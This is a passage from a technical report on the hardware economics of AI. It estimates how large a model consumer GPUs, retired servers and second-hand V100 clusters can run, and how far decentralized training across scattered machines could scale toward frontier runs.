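Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated the largest model that fits on a gaming card at 4 bits per weight. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than 4 bits, to leave room for the scaling factors. At that size, a 40-billion-parameter model needs 21.6 GB for its weights. The KV cache for about 8,000 tokens adds about 7 GB and the supporting software another 2 GB, so the model nearly fills the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters.

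Longer texts leave less memory for the model's weights. Some models now produce 20,000 tokens while reasoning about a single question. At that length, the KV cache grows to about 16 GB by the same estimate, and the largest model that fits on the RTX 5090 drops to about 25 billion parameters.

In practice, programs store some weights more precisely than others. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format, Q4_K_M, that uses about 4 bits per weight in some of a model's matrices and about 6 in others. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up 404 GB in this format, an average of 4.8 bits per parameter.

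Rounding the weights of a finished model can make its answers worse, which Wang and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of running large models locally. This is becoming less of a problem because developers increasingly train and release models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats themselves, so home users can run those models with exactly the weights the developers intended.

### Models that use only part of their weights

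A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory but reads only a small part of it for each token. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a selection step sends each token to a few of them. The machine has to hold all the experts in memory because the next token may be sent to different ones.

The table applies the bandwidth limit to three machines. The desktop has 96 GB of memory and reads 80 GB per second. The graphics card has 24 GB and reads 1,000 GB per second. The server has two CPUs with 1,150 GB of memory and reads 1,228 GB per second. All the models use 4 bits per weight, and the figures exclude the KV cache.

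| Parameters | Memory needed | Read per token | Desktop CPU, tokens/s | Graphics card, tokens/s | Two-CPU server, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, all active | 4 GB | 4 GB | 20 | 250 | 307 |
| 32 billion, all active | 16 GB | 16 GB | 5 | 63 | 77 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 53 | 667 | 819 |
| 120 billion, 5 billion active | 60 GB | 2.5 GB | 32 | does not fit | 491 |
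| 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | 525 GB | 24.5 GB | does not fit | does not fit | 50 |

The highest figures are unrealistic because other delays matter more when each read takes only a millisecond or two. But the desktop could run the 120-billion-parameter model faster than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The largest model would need 17 RTX 5090 cards, while the server can hold it in ordinary memory and still run it at a useful speed. If all 1.05 trillion parameters were active, the server's limit would be 2.3 tokens per second.

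Ordinary memory is also much cheaper. Wang and colleagues put it at about $3 per GB, compared with $30 for the stacked memory in data-center GPUs. At those prices, 525 GB of ordinary memory costs about $1,600, and the same amount of stacked memory costs about $16,000.

### A trillion parameters on two CPUs

A computer with a large memory and a graphics card can divide the work between the CPU and the card. Copying the active experts to the card for every token would be slow, because a PCIe 5.0 connection carries only about 64 GB per second in each direction and would take 0.38 seconds to copy 24.5 GB. Hybrid programs therefore leave the experts in main memory, where the CPU runs them, and give the graphics card the parts of the model that every token uses.

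KTransformers, a hybrid program from 2025, generated about 16 tokens per second with a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size as DeepSeek-R1, on a server with two Intel Xeon processors. Wang and colleagues calculated that it used only about half of the server's memory bandwidth, and they wrote a faster program for a machine with two AMD server CPUs, 1.15 TB of memory and two RTX 5090 cards. These are their results for a single user with fairly short texts:

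| Model | Program | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | ik_llama.cpp | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | KTransformers | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | Wang and colleagues | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original 8-bit | Wang and colleagues | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters, original 8-bit | Wang and colleagues | 22.4 |

Part of the gain came from better SIMD code. The CPUs have no instructions for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the program expands the weights to 16 bits inside the core. It also applies each scaling factor once per block of 128 weights, after adding up the products. These changes raised the central matrix routine's read speed from 678 to 947 GB per second, but the complete program stayed well below the bandwidth limit. The experts for one token of the 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 amount to about 20 GB, which the CPUs could read in 17 milliseconds at full bandwidth, but each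 token took 47 milliseconds. The other 30 went to reading at less than full bandwidth, the graphics card's share of the work, and coordination between the processors.

Long prompts need a different method because they require much more arithmetic. KTransformers processes them mostly on the CPU and takes about 20 seconds for 8,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues estimated that KTransformers would take 100 seconds for 32,000. Their program instead sends all the experts through the graphics card, loading some while the card computes with others. It can process 32,000 tokens in under 30 seconds. Moving 671 GB to the card takes at least 10 seconds however short the prompt is, so the program uses this method only for prompts above about 4,000 tokens.

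Later programs choose between the two methods as they run. Apex, the system in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026), bases the choice on how many tokens are waiting for each expert. An expert with many tokens is worth copying to the graphics card, while one with few can run on the CPU.

Few people own a machine like the one in these tests. Wang and colleagues call its CPUs low-end, but they mean low-end for servers, and the machine can read 24 memory modules in parallel. An ordinary desktop has two memory channels and usually much less than 96 GB of memory. Retired servers come closer. A two-processor Xeon server from 2017 can read about 256 GB per second, so with enough memory it could run the 1.05-trillion-parameter model at up to 10 tokens per second.

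### A cluster of retired cards

Data centers also retire their GPUs. The V100, released in 2017, sold for about $10,000 in 2018. By March 2026, the 16 GB version cost about $60 per card in bulk. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built DumpsterCluster from 128 V100s and second-hand processors, memory and motherboards. The parts cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. The team tested the used parts under load before installing them and ran the cluster for a year.

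DumpsterCluster served Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes 140 GB, so it has to be spread over many cards. The usual method splits every layer across several GPUs, which must exchange results within each layer. DumpsterCluster instead gives each card one or more whole layers, in a chain of up to 80 cards. Each card passes only its finished output to the next, and the host CPUs send this data while the GPUs work on other requests.

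This keeps all the cards busy if there are enough users, but it doesn't speed up the answer to any one user. A single token has to pass through the cards one after another, and each card can read at most 900 GB per second. With 16-bit weights, one user therefore gets at most 900 / 140 = 6.4 tokens per second, however many cards are in the chain.

The next table shows figures from Cao and colleagues for generating long answers with the 70-billion-parameter model. The costs are calculated by spreading the price of the hardware over three years of constant use.

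| | 128 V100 | 8 A100 | 8 H100 | 8 B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all users | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| Hardware price | $7,680 | $46,400 | $148,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost per million tokens, electricity at 5.6 cents per kWh | $0.09 | $0.10 | $0.16 | $0.26 |
| Cost per million tokens, electricity at 12 cents per kWh | $0.15 | $0.11 | $0.16 | $0.26 |

By these figures, the retired V100s are the cheapest option when electricity costs 5.6 cents, the price given for Chinese industry, but second-hand A100 cards are cheaper at the American price of 12 cents.

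Several details make the result less certain. The speed given for 128 cards is exactly eight times the speed for 16 cards (317 tokens per second), so it was probably calculated, not measured. The $7,680 covers only the V100 cards, whereas the B200 price covers a complete system. Counting the full $22,000 adds about 6 cents per million tokens. The electricity figures also look low, because they imply an average of about 72 watts per V100 in every test, and Nvidia rates the card at up to 300 watts.

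Based on the full price of both systems and the published power figures, DumpsterCluster is cheaper than the new B200 system if electricity costs less than about 18 cents per kWh. If each card actually drew 250 watts, the threshold would fall to about 5 cents, which is below the price of electricity in China.

Old hardware compares better when it is used only occasionally. If both systems ran a tenth of the time and were otherwise switched off, the hardware cost per million tokens would rise to about $2.57 for the B200 system and $0.92 for the V100s. The V100s would then be cheaper at either electricity price, even if each card drew 250 watts.

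The cluster's results depended heavily on the task. On a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, it processed 224,000 tokens per second when prompts were long and answers were short, compared with 63,000 for a single B200. When prompts were short and answers were long, the 128 V100s produced 8,128 tokens per second and the single B200 produced 26,037, although the V100s together have 14 times the B200's memory bandwidth.

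The used parts were more reliable than one might expect. There were 58 incidents in a year, and a reset or restart fixed 50 of them. The other eight were failures of five CPUs, two network cards and only one GPU. But with Chinese grid electricity, running the 70-billion-parameter model on the used hardware caused about 16 times the carbon emissions per token of the B200 system when generating long answers, and about 41 times with long prompts.

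Cao and colleagues also point out that V100s are cheap because few people want them. If reuse became popular, prices would rise and reduce the advantage. This has already happened to the BC250, a surplus server board with a CPU and a GPU on one AMD chip. Hackaday describes how a hobbyist got language models running on one and says prices have risen significantly as word has spread.

### How far consumer hardware lags behind

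In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available at a given time. It counted only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and assumed 4-bit weights. On average, a gaming card could match the frontier after this delay:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 6.3 months |
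| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users who compare two answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from May 2026, for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had been four months behind on average in its combined index of capabilities. Many of the strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so the lag for models that run on a single gaming card is probably longer. The lag can also vary by field. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

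Two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally useful. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. In its data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly more than the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, while Claude scored 77%. The longer lag in user votes also suggests that short tests miss something. The estimate also assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, which is too little for many agent tasks.

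Not all of the assumptions favour small models. The comparison excludes models that don't fit entirely on the card, including large mixture-of-experts models that also use the computer's main memory.

Many everyday questions don't need a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that local models successfully answered 88.7% of about a million single questions. In a separate comparison, the share that local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The 88.7% figure is optimistic because it counts a question as answered if any of several local models got it right. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, managed 71.4%, and it needs a computer such as an Apple M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. For ordinary chat questions, another AI model compared the answers with those of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a tie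 counted as a success. Most of the test consisted of single questions and answers, so it is weaker evidence about long projects.

### Many users and long tasks

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much a company gains from serving many users in batches. Its example is Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. With hundreds of users, almost every expert has some token to process, so the rack has to read all 500 GB of 4-bit weights at each step. Together, the GPUs can do this in 0.87 milliseconds. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, each additional user adds little to that time until there are about 870 users, when arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 tokens per second per rack after adjusting its calculation to fit measured speeds.

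The hybrid server of Wang and colleagues produced 33.6 tokens per second for two users of DeepSeek-R1, a model of roughly similar size. Matching one rack would take nearly 12,000 of these servers, which would cost far more. Adding users helps the server much less than it helps the rack, because two tokens usually go to different experts and the CPUs have to read both sets. Compared with one user, two users raised the server's total output 1.56-fold, and six raised it only 1.61-fold.

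Small models gain more from batching on consumer cards. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an RTX 5090 running the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model used 42 watt-hours per million tokens with 32 simultaneous users and 25 watt-hours with 64. Zähl and colleagues measured about 2.4 joules per token, or 650 watt-hours per million tokens, for a 7-billion-parameter model with one user on the RTX 4060 Ti. The cards and models differ, but much of the gap comes from sharing each read of the weights among users.

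Gaming cards also offer cheap arithmetic. According to *Puro-2B* (2026), an RTX 5090 delivers about 2.7 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's H200 data-center GPU. Data-center chips do better on energy, memory and links between chips. Figures from Cao and colleagues show that the B200 system needs about 0.06 kWh to generate a million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model, while the V100s need 1 kWh. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-center chips achieved at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same model. They tested one question at a time, so that gap doesn't include the benefit of large batches.

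Agents widen the difference because they work with long texts. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache to about 35 KB per token, but a session of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 GB. An RTX 5090 could hold seven such sessions if it stored nothing else, while the GB200 rack, with 13.4 TB, could hold more than 2,000 along with the model. The hardware also has to read the long cache for every new token, and users with different texts can't share it. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

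Operators of agent services also move caches between chips and between kinds of memory, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes, so they need fast links. Data-center hardware has improved quickly in these respects. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

Someone running one agent at home has enough memory for one long session, but may have to wait. At 20 tokens per second, an agent that produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts takes about 17 minutes to do so. This is acceptable for work left running overnight, but too slow for a programmer who wants to check each change.

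## Can scattered existing machines train a large model?

Training a model is harder to spread across machines than running one, because the machines all work on the same set of weights and have to keep combining their results. Training also needs much more memory. Running a model takes one computer, so a thousand people can each run a copy at home without their machines exchanging data.

### Memory and link speed

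Training programs usually store each parameter in both 16-bit and 32-bit form, which takes 6 bytes, and its 16-bit gradient takes another 2. Adam, the most common training method, also keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 GB for a model with 10 billion parameters, plus memory for the intermediate results used in the backward pass.

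An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. It can run a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, but by this count it can train a model of at most 2 billion parameters. A program can keep Adam's averages and the 32-bit weights in the computer's main memory, which leaves only 4 bytes per parameter on the card, but the computer then needs far more main memory than most people's machines have.

The gradients of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 20 GB at 16 bits each. An H100 can send them to another H100 in the same server in about 0.04 seconds, at 450 GB per second. A home connection that uploads 100 Mbit per second needs about 27 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 Mbit per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, machines that exchanged 32-bit gradients after every step would need about 5,000 years to train a model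 the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters).

### Ways of splitting the work

Data parallelism divides each batch among machines, as multicore programs divide it among cores, and every machine holds a complete copy of the model. This is simple, and no part of the model is lost if a machine drops out. But as Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out, the machine with the least memory limits how large a model the group can train.

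Data centers get around this by splitting the model across GPUs. In fully sharded training, each GPU stores a slice of every layer and fetches the other slices as it needs them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) gives this traffic as the main reason large training runs need links approaching 1 TB per second, so the method is far too slow over the internet.

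Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few whole layers, as DumpsterCluster did with its V100s. In training, error signals also travel back along the chain. A gaming card can therefore help train a model much too large for it, but each machine still has to pass on a lot of data. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report figures for an 8.6-billion-parameter model that their company, Pluralis, trained this way. For each text of 4,096 tokens, a machine has to pass on 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 Mbit at 32 bits per number. That takes more than 3 seconds at 200 Mbit per second, while a typical contributor's card took about 0.28 seconds to do the arithmetic between transfers. The slowest stage also limits the speed of the whole pipeline.

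### Fewer and smaller messages

For data parallelism, the most influential remedy is to exchange results less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), all groups of machines start from the same weights θ. Each group trains alone on its own data for, say, 500 ordinary steps and ends up with slightly different weights θᵢ. The groups then average their total changes, θ − θᵢ, apply the average to θ with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result. With eight groups, this method matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

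The groups' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI cites later measurements in which going from one group to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much arithmetic as a centralized one, but nobody has tested this near that scale.

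Machines can also send less data in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the weight changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a factor of 146. The machines also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full 32-bit gradients after every step.

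A machine stores the numbers it leaves out and adds them to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction is eventually sent. But some updates arrive late and all of them are rounded, which can slow learning, and the stored numbers take up as much memory as another copy of the model.

In a pipeline, the machines pass on results for every text, so waiting longer between exchanges does not help. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the messages smaller by restricting what the layers can produce. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. If every layer may add only combinations of the same few fixed patterns, a machine can send just the amount of each pattern, and the next machine can rebuild the full list exactly. In the Pluralis model, about 51 numbers replace 5,120,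 and the message shrinks from 671 Mbit to under 7 Mbit. Ramasinghe and colleagues report training models with billions of parameters over links as slow as 80 Mbit per second. The restriction makes the model less flexible, because a network the size of an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model then has only 8.6 billion parameters to train.

### Machines that leave

Standard training software is designed for a fixed set of machines. If one drops out, the whole job stops and restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This is tolerable in a data center, although Avraham and colleagues count 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Computers owned by hundreds of strangers would interrupt the job far more often.

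When machines drop out, a data-parallel group can average over those that remain. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) had every machine send a signal every 2 seconds and removed any that had been silent for 6 seconds. This worked when one machine left at a time, but when four of twelve left at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint.

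A pipeline needs spare copies of every stage, because losing any one stage breaks the pipeline. In tests by Avraham and colleagues on a 1-billion-parameter model, training quality fell when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part in the averaging, and it recovered after the team removed the failing machines.

### Data-center chips linked over the internet

INTELLECT-1, the first of the large runs, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days in autumn 2024. It used up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s, lent by 30 contributors. The servers trained for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged their changes to the model in 8-bit form. When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange took a median of 103 seconds and the GPUs were busy 96% of the time. When servers in Europe and Asia took part, the exchange took 469 seconds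 and the GPUs were busy 83% of the time. If the servers had exchanged changes after every step, they would mostly have stood idle, since a step took about 23 seconds and sending 20 GB over the slowest links, at 500 Mbit per second, takes more than 5 minutes.

The finished model, INTELLECT-1, worked, but its performance was mediocre. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Meta's first Llama models, trained conventionally on as many tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 did worse than the smaller Llama on a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

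Covenant-72B was much larger, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Anyone could join without permission, and a program scored each participant's contribution by how much it improved the model on sample texts. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 at a time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023 that used almost twice as many tokens. It scored lower than Llama 2 on several other tests. These results show that training over internet links did not ruin the model, but they can't be used to measure how much quality was lost, because the two models had different training data.

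Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, with links limited to 500 Mbit per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. Each participant's update is still about 2 GB after 146-fold compression, and each participant has to download up to 19 others. That takes about 10 minutes at 500 Mbit per second, which would keep the GPUs busy for at most two-thirds of the time, not the reported 94.5%. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but few homes have connections that fast.

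Few people could have joined from home, because each participant needed at least eight B200s, which Macrocosmos says cost about $50 per hour. Macrocosmos's own run, Orion-100B, lowered that requirement by using a pipeline. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, 48 single A100s in five American data centers trained a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65% of centralized speed, at $1.25 per hour for each participant. The A100 dates from 2020, so this is some evidence that older data-center chips can help train large models. But the cluster was so small that even at peak speed it would need about 15 months to train a model of this size on 1 trillion tokens.

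Other results are mixed. Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience on 1.2 trillion tokens over its Psyche network. When Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that in a later Psyche run, 24 machines did all their communication while computing, so it added no delay, and that the resulting model beat a centrally trained version. Another company, 0G, advertises a 357-fold speedup for its method of training a 107-billion-parameter model, but the baseline is a full exchange at every step, which no one would use on slow links.

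Large companies are interested for a different reason. Training across scattered machines could let them keep older chips in service or use spare ones wherever they are. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) described a version of DiLoCo that trained a model over internet-speed links more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization, and that could combine two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. Reusing chips this way is also a kind of repurposing, but these chips were made for AI.

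### Runs on consumer cards

Pluralis has run the main tests on hardware that people might already own. In September 2025 it trained Node0-7.5B, a 7.5-billion-parameter model, using, by its own count, more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. The run was short, covering 36.6 billion tokens, or about five per parameter, compared with 100 per parameter for INTELLECT-1.

Pluralis-8B, the model with the restricted layers, was trained for 40 days in May and June 2026 on 500 billion tokens. The company divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, each with several copies on different machines. Small coordinating programs sent each text through one machine per stage, giving more work to faster machines and skipping those that had failed. The copies of a stage updated their weights separately. Every 20 steps they averaged a different 5% of the weights in the background, so each weight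 was averaged once every 400 steps.

A new machine first had to download the current weights of its stage. It then received averages for 400 steps without contributing any, and processed texts for another 100 steps before they counted. With these precautions, 669 arrivals and 607 departures caused no lasting damage. When a large group of machines left at once around step 40,000, the model's error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

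The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Its GPUs had a combined peak speed of about 40,000 TFLOP/s, equal to that of 40 H100s. Relative to peak speed, it processed tokens 63% as fast as a cluster of H100s does with a similar model, so roughly 25 H100s in a data center could have done the same work.

Avraham and colleagues also compared the training error with that of a reference run on a reliable cluster. The reference run's error was slightly lower, but the two curves stayed close. This shows that the unreliable machines did little harm, though the reference run covered less than half as many steps. Because both runs used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, measuring the effect of the compression would require a comparison with an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model.

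The run was only partly a test of home computers. Contributors supplied 330 machines over the whole run, with about 60 active at a time. Of the 330, 55% had gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the 5090. The rest had professional cards or the L40S, a data-center card that was the most common model by the end. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, which suggests rented or institutional servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home GPUs with machines from cloud companies and from small operators who rent out GPUs. Most gaming computers could not meet the entry requirements of 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 Mbit per second.

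The company also did much of the work itself. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and supplied four machines for each of the five middle stages. Only its machines computed the averages. If its machines in the middle stages were the same as those in the first, the contributors supplied about 44% of the combined peak speed.

During the run, 612 computers or networks asked to join, but about two-thirds never got in, mostly because Pluralis admitted only 60 contributors at a time. The company could not simply raise the limit, because the last stage was the slowest and adding machines to it would have made its copies drift further apart. Avraham and colleagues decided against doing so because the drift would have harmed learning more than the extra speed helped.

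Another run in September 2026, Pluralis-13B, tested a new version of the system on 62.4 billion tokens. The next table gives the training computation for the runs whose size is known. The figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI, and the figure for Pluralis-8B comes from Avraham and colleagues. The others come from the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
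|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs in total | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | about 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the company's | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
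| Pluralis-13B (2026) | home, cloud and marketplace GPUs | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

### Reinforcement learning as an easier case

Scattered machines are much better suited to reinforcement learning, the part of modern training in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so a machine can do it alone and send back only text, which is tiny compared with gradients.

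*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large experiment of this kind, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model and let contributors join without permission. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI. They generated attempts using weights that could be a few steps out of date, so they did not have to wait for each update. Inference used about four times as much computation as computing the updates, so roughly 80% of the work needed no fast links.

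The generating machines still have to download new weights from time to time. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB in 16 bits, which takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 Mbit per second. The method also starts from a finished model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, so someone had already done the most expensive part of the training in a data center.

### The distance to a frontier model

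Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* treats xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run yet, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest estimate Epoch AI had published by September 2025. That is about 16,000 times the computation used to train Pluralis-8B, whose machines would have needed nearly 1,800 years to match it.

Suppose that a consumer card contributes 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second. This is about a quarter of the RTX 5090's peak for 16-bit matrix arithmetic with 32-bit sums, and the GPUs in the Pluralis-8B run also achieved 24% of their peak on average. Then

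5 × 10²⁶ / (5 × 10¹³) = 10¹³ card-seconds ≈ 320,000 card-years

To finish in three months, the project would need about 1.3 million cards running day and night. If they were all RTX 5090s, they could draw about 750 megawatts. With older and smaller cards, the project would need more of them.

A run of that size would also lose more to communication than one with a hundred machines. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, or 500 cards with 32 GB each, so 1.3 million cards would hold about 2,600 copies. If Epoch AI's extrapolation for DiLoCo held for that many copies, the run would need four to five times as much arithmetic, and the number of cards would rise to about 6 million. The extrapolation is based on runs with at most eight groups, so the real penalty could be much smaller or larger.

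Decentralized training runs have been growing faster than frontier runs. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold per year. The decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller and would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. Epoch AI considers this unlikely within the decade, because the projects would have to attract far more hardware. Based on the size of past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network, it estimates that today's decentralized networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

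The newer runs suggest that the 20-fold trend may already have slowed. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used about 8 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold per year, no faster than at the frontier. But two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and on consumer cards, computation increased 19-fold in the nine months between Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B. That large an increase was easier to achieve because Node0-7.5B was a very short run.

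Supporters of decentralized training think sceptics overrate the technical problem. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical obstacle. Slow links matter less as models grow, because machines do more computing for every byte they send. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the numbers passed between machines per token but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. Epoch AI agrees that bandwidth probably won't be the limit any time soon. As for hardware, Jaghouar and colleagues point to Bitcoin, which grew in 12 years from a few personal computers to a network drawing more than 10 gigawatts because people were paid to take part.

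The argument about width holds for links, but wider layers also need more memory. Avraham and colleagues use the rule that a layer of width d has about 12d² weights. A layer of width 5,120 therefore has about 310 million weights and needs about 5 GB for training. At 16,384, the width of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, a layer has 3.2 billion weights and needs 52 GB. An RTX 5090 could hold one layer of that size only if most of the values that training stores for it, such as Adam's averages, stayed in main memory, and each text would have to pass through more than a hundred machines in turn. The comparison with Bitcoin also weakens the case for existing hardware. Once mining paid well, people bought machines designed only for mining, and paid AI training would give them the same reason to buy data-center chips. In the Pluralis-8B run, the share of RTX 4090s fell from 32% to 9% within about a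 month as newer and larger cards replaced them.

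## How much computing power exists outside AI data centers, and how much of it could be diverted?

Matching a training run like Grok 4's in three months would take between 1.3 million and 6 million RTX 5090 cards. The public owns far more graphics hardware than that, but most of it is slower and has less memory. Multiplying the number of devices in use by their speed at AI arithmetic gives an estimate of the total computing power, but how much of it anyone could obtain has to be estimated separately.

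### The count of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2,000 trillion operations per second, not counting the gain from skipping zeros. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. An RTX 4060, a common mid-range gaming card with a peak of about 120 trillion, would count as 0.06. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, so it overstates how useful consumer hardware would be for AI.

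The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, 6.9 million by the end of 2024 and 12.6 million by mid-2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments of about 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, which brings the year-end total to about 21 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a later cut in the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, which lowers the total by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents.

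*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, gives a 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit capacity between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which puts the mid-2026 total at about 32 million H100-equivalents. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for single chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count includes retired chips, but this matters little because most of the capacity is less than two years old. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the count excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs, so they can be added separately without double-counting.

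### How many gaming GPUs are in use

The main source on consumer GPUs is Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports that 12.5 million graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts that 193 million will be in use by 2030, about four years' worth of shipments at that rate. These forecasts are not very stable. The firm's forecast for cards in use in 2028 rose from 119 million in late 2024, as reported by TechPowerUp, to 172 million in GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) also notes that the firm counts cards shipped, which may not have been sold yet.

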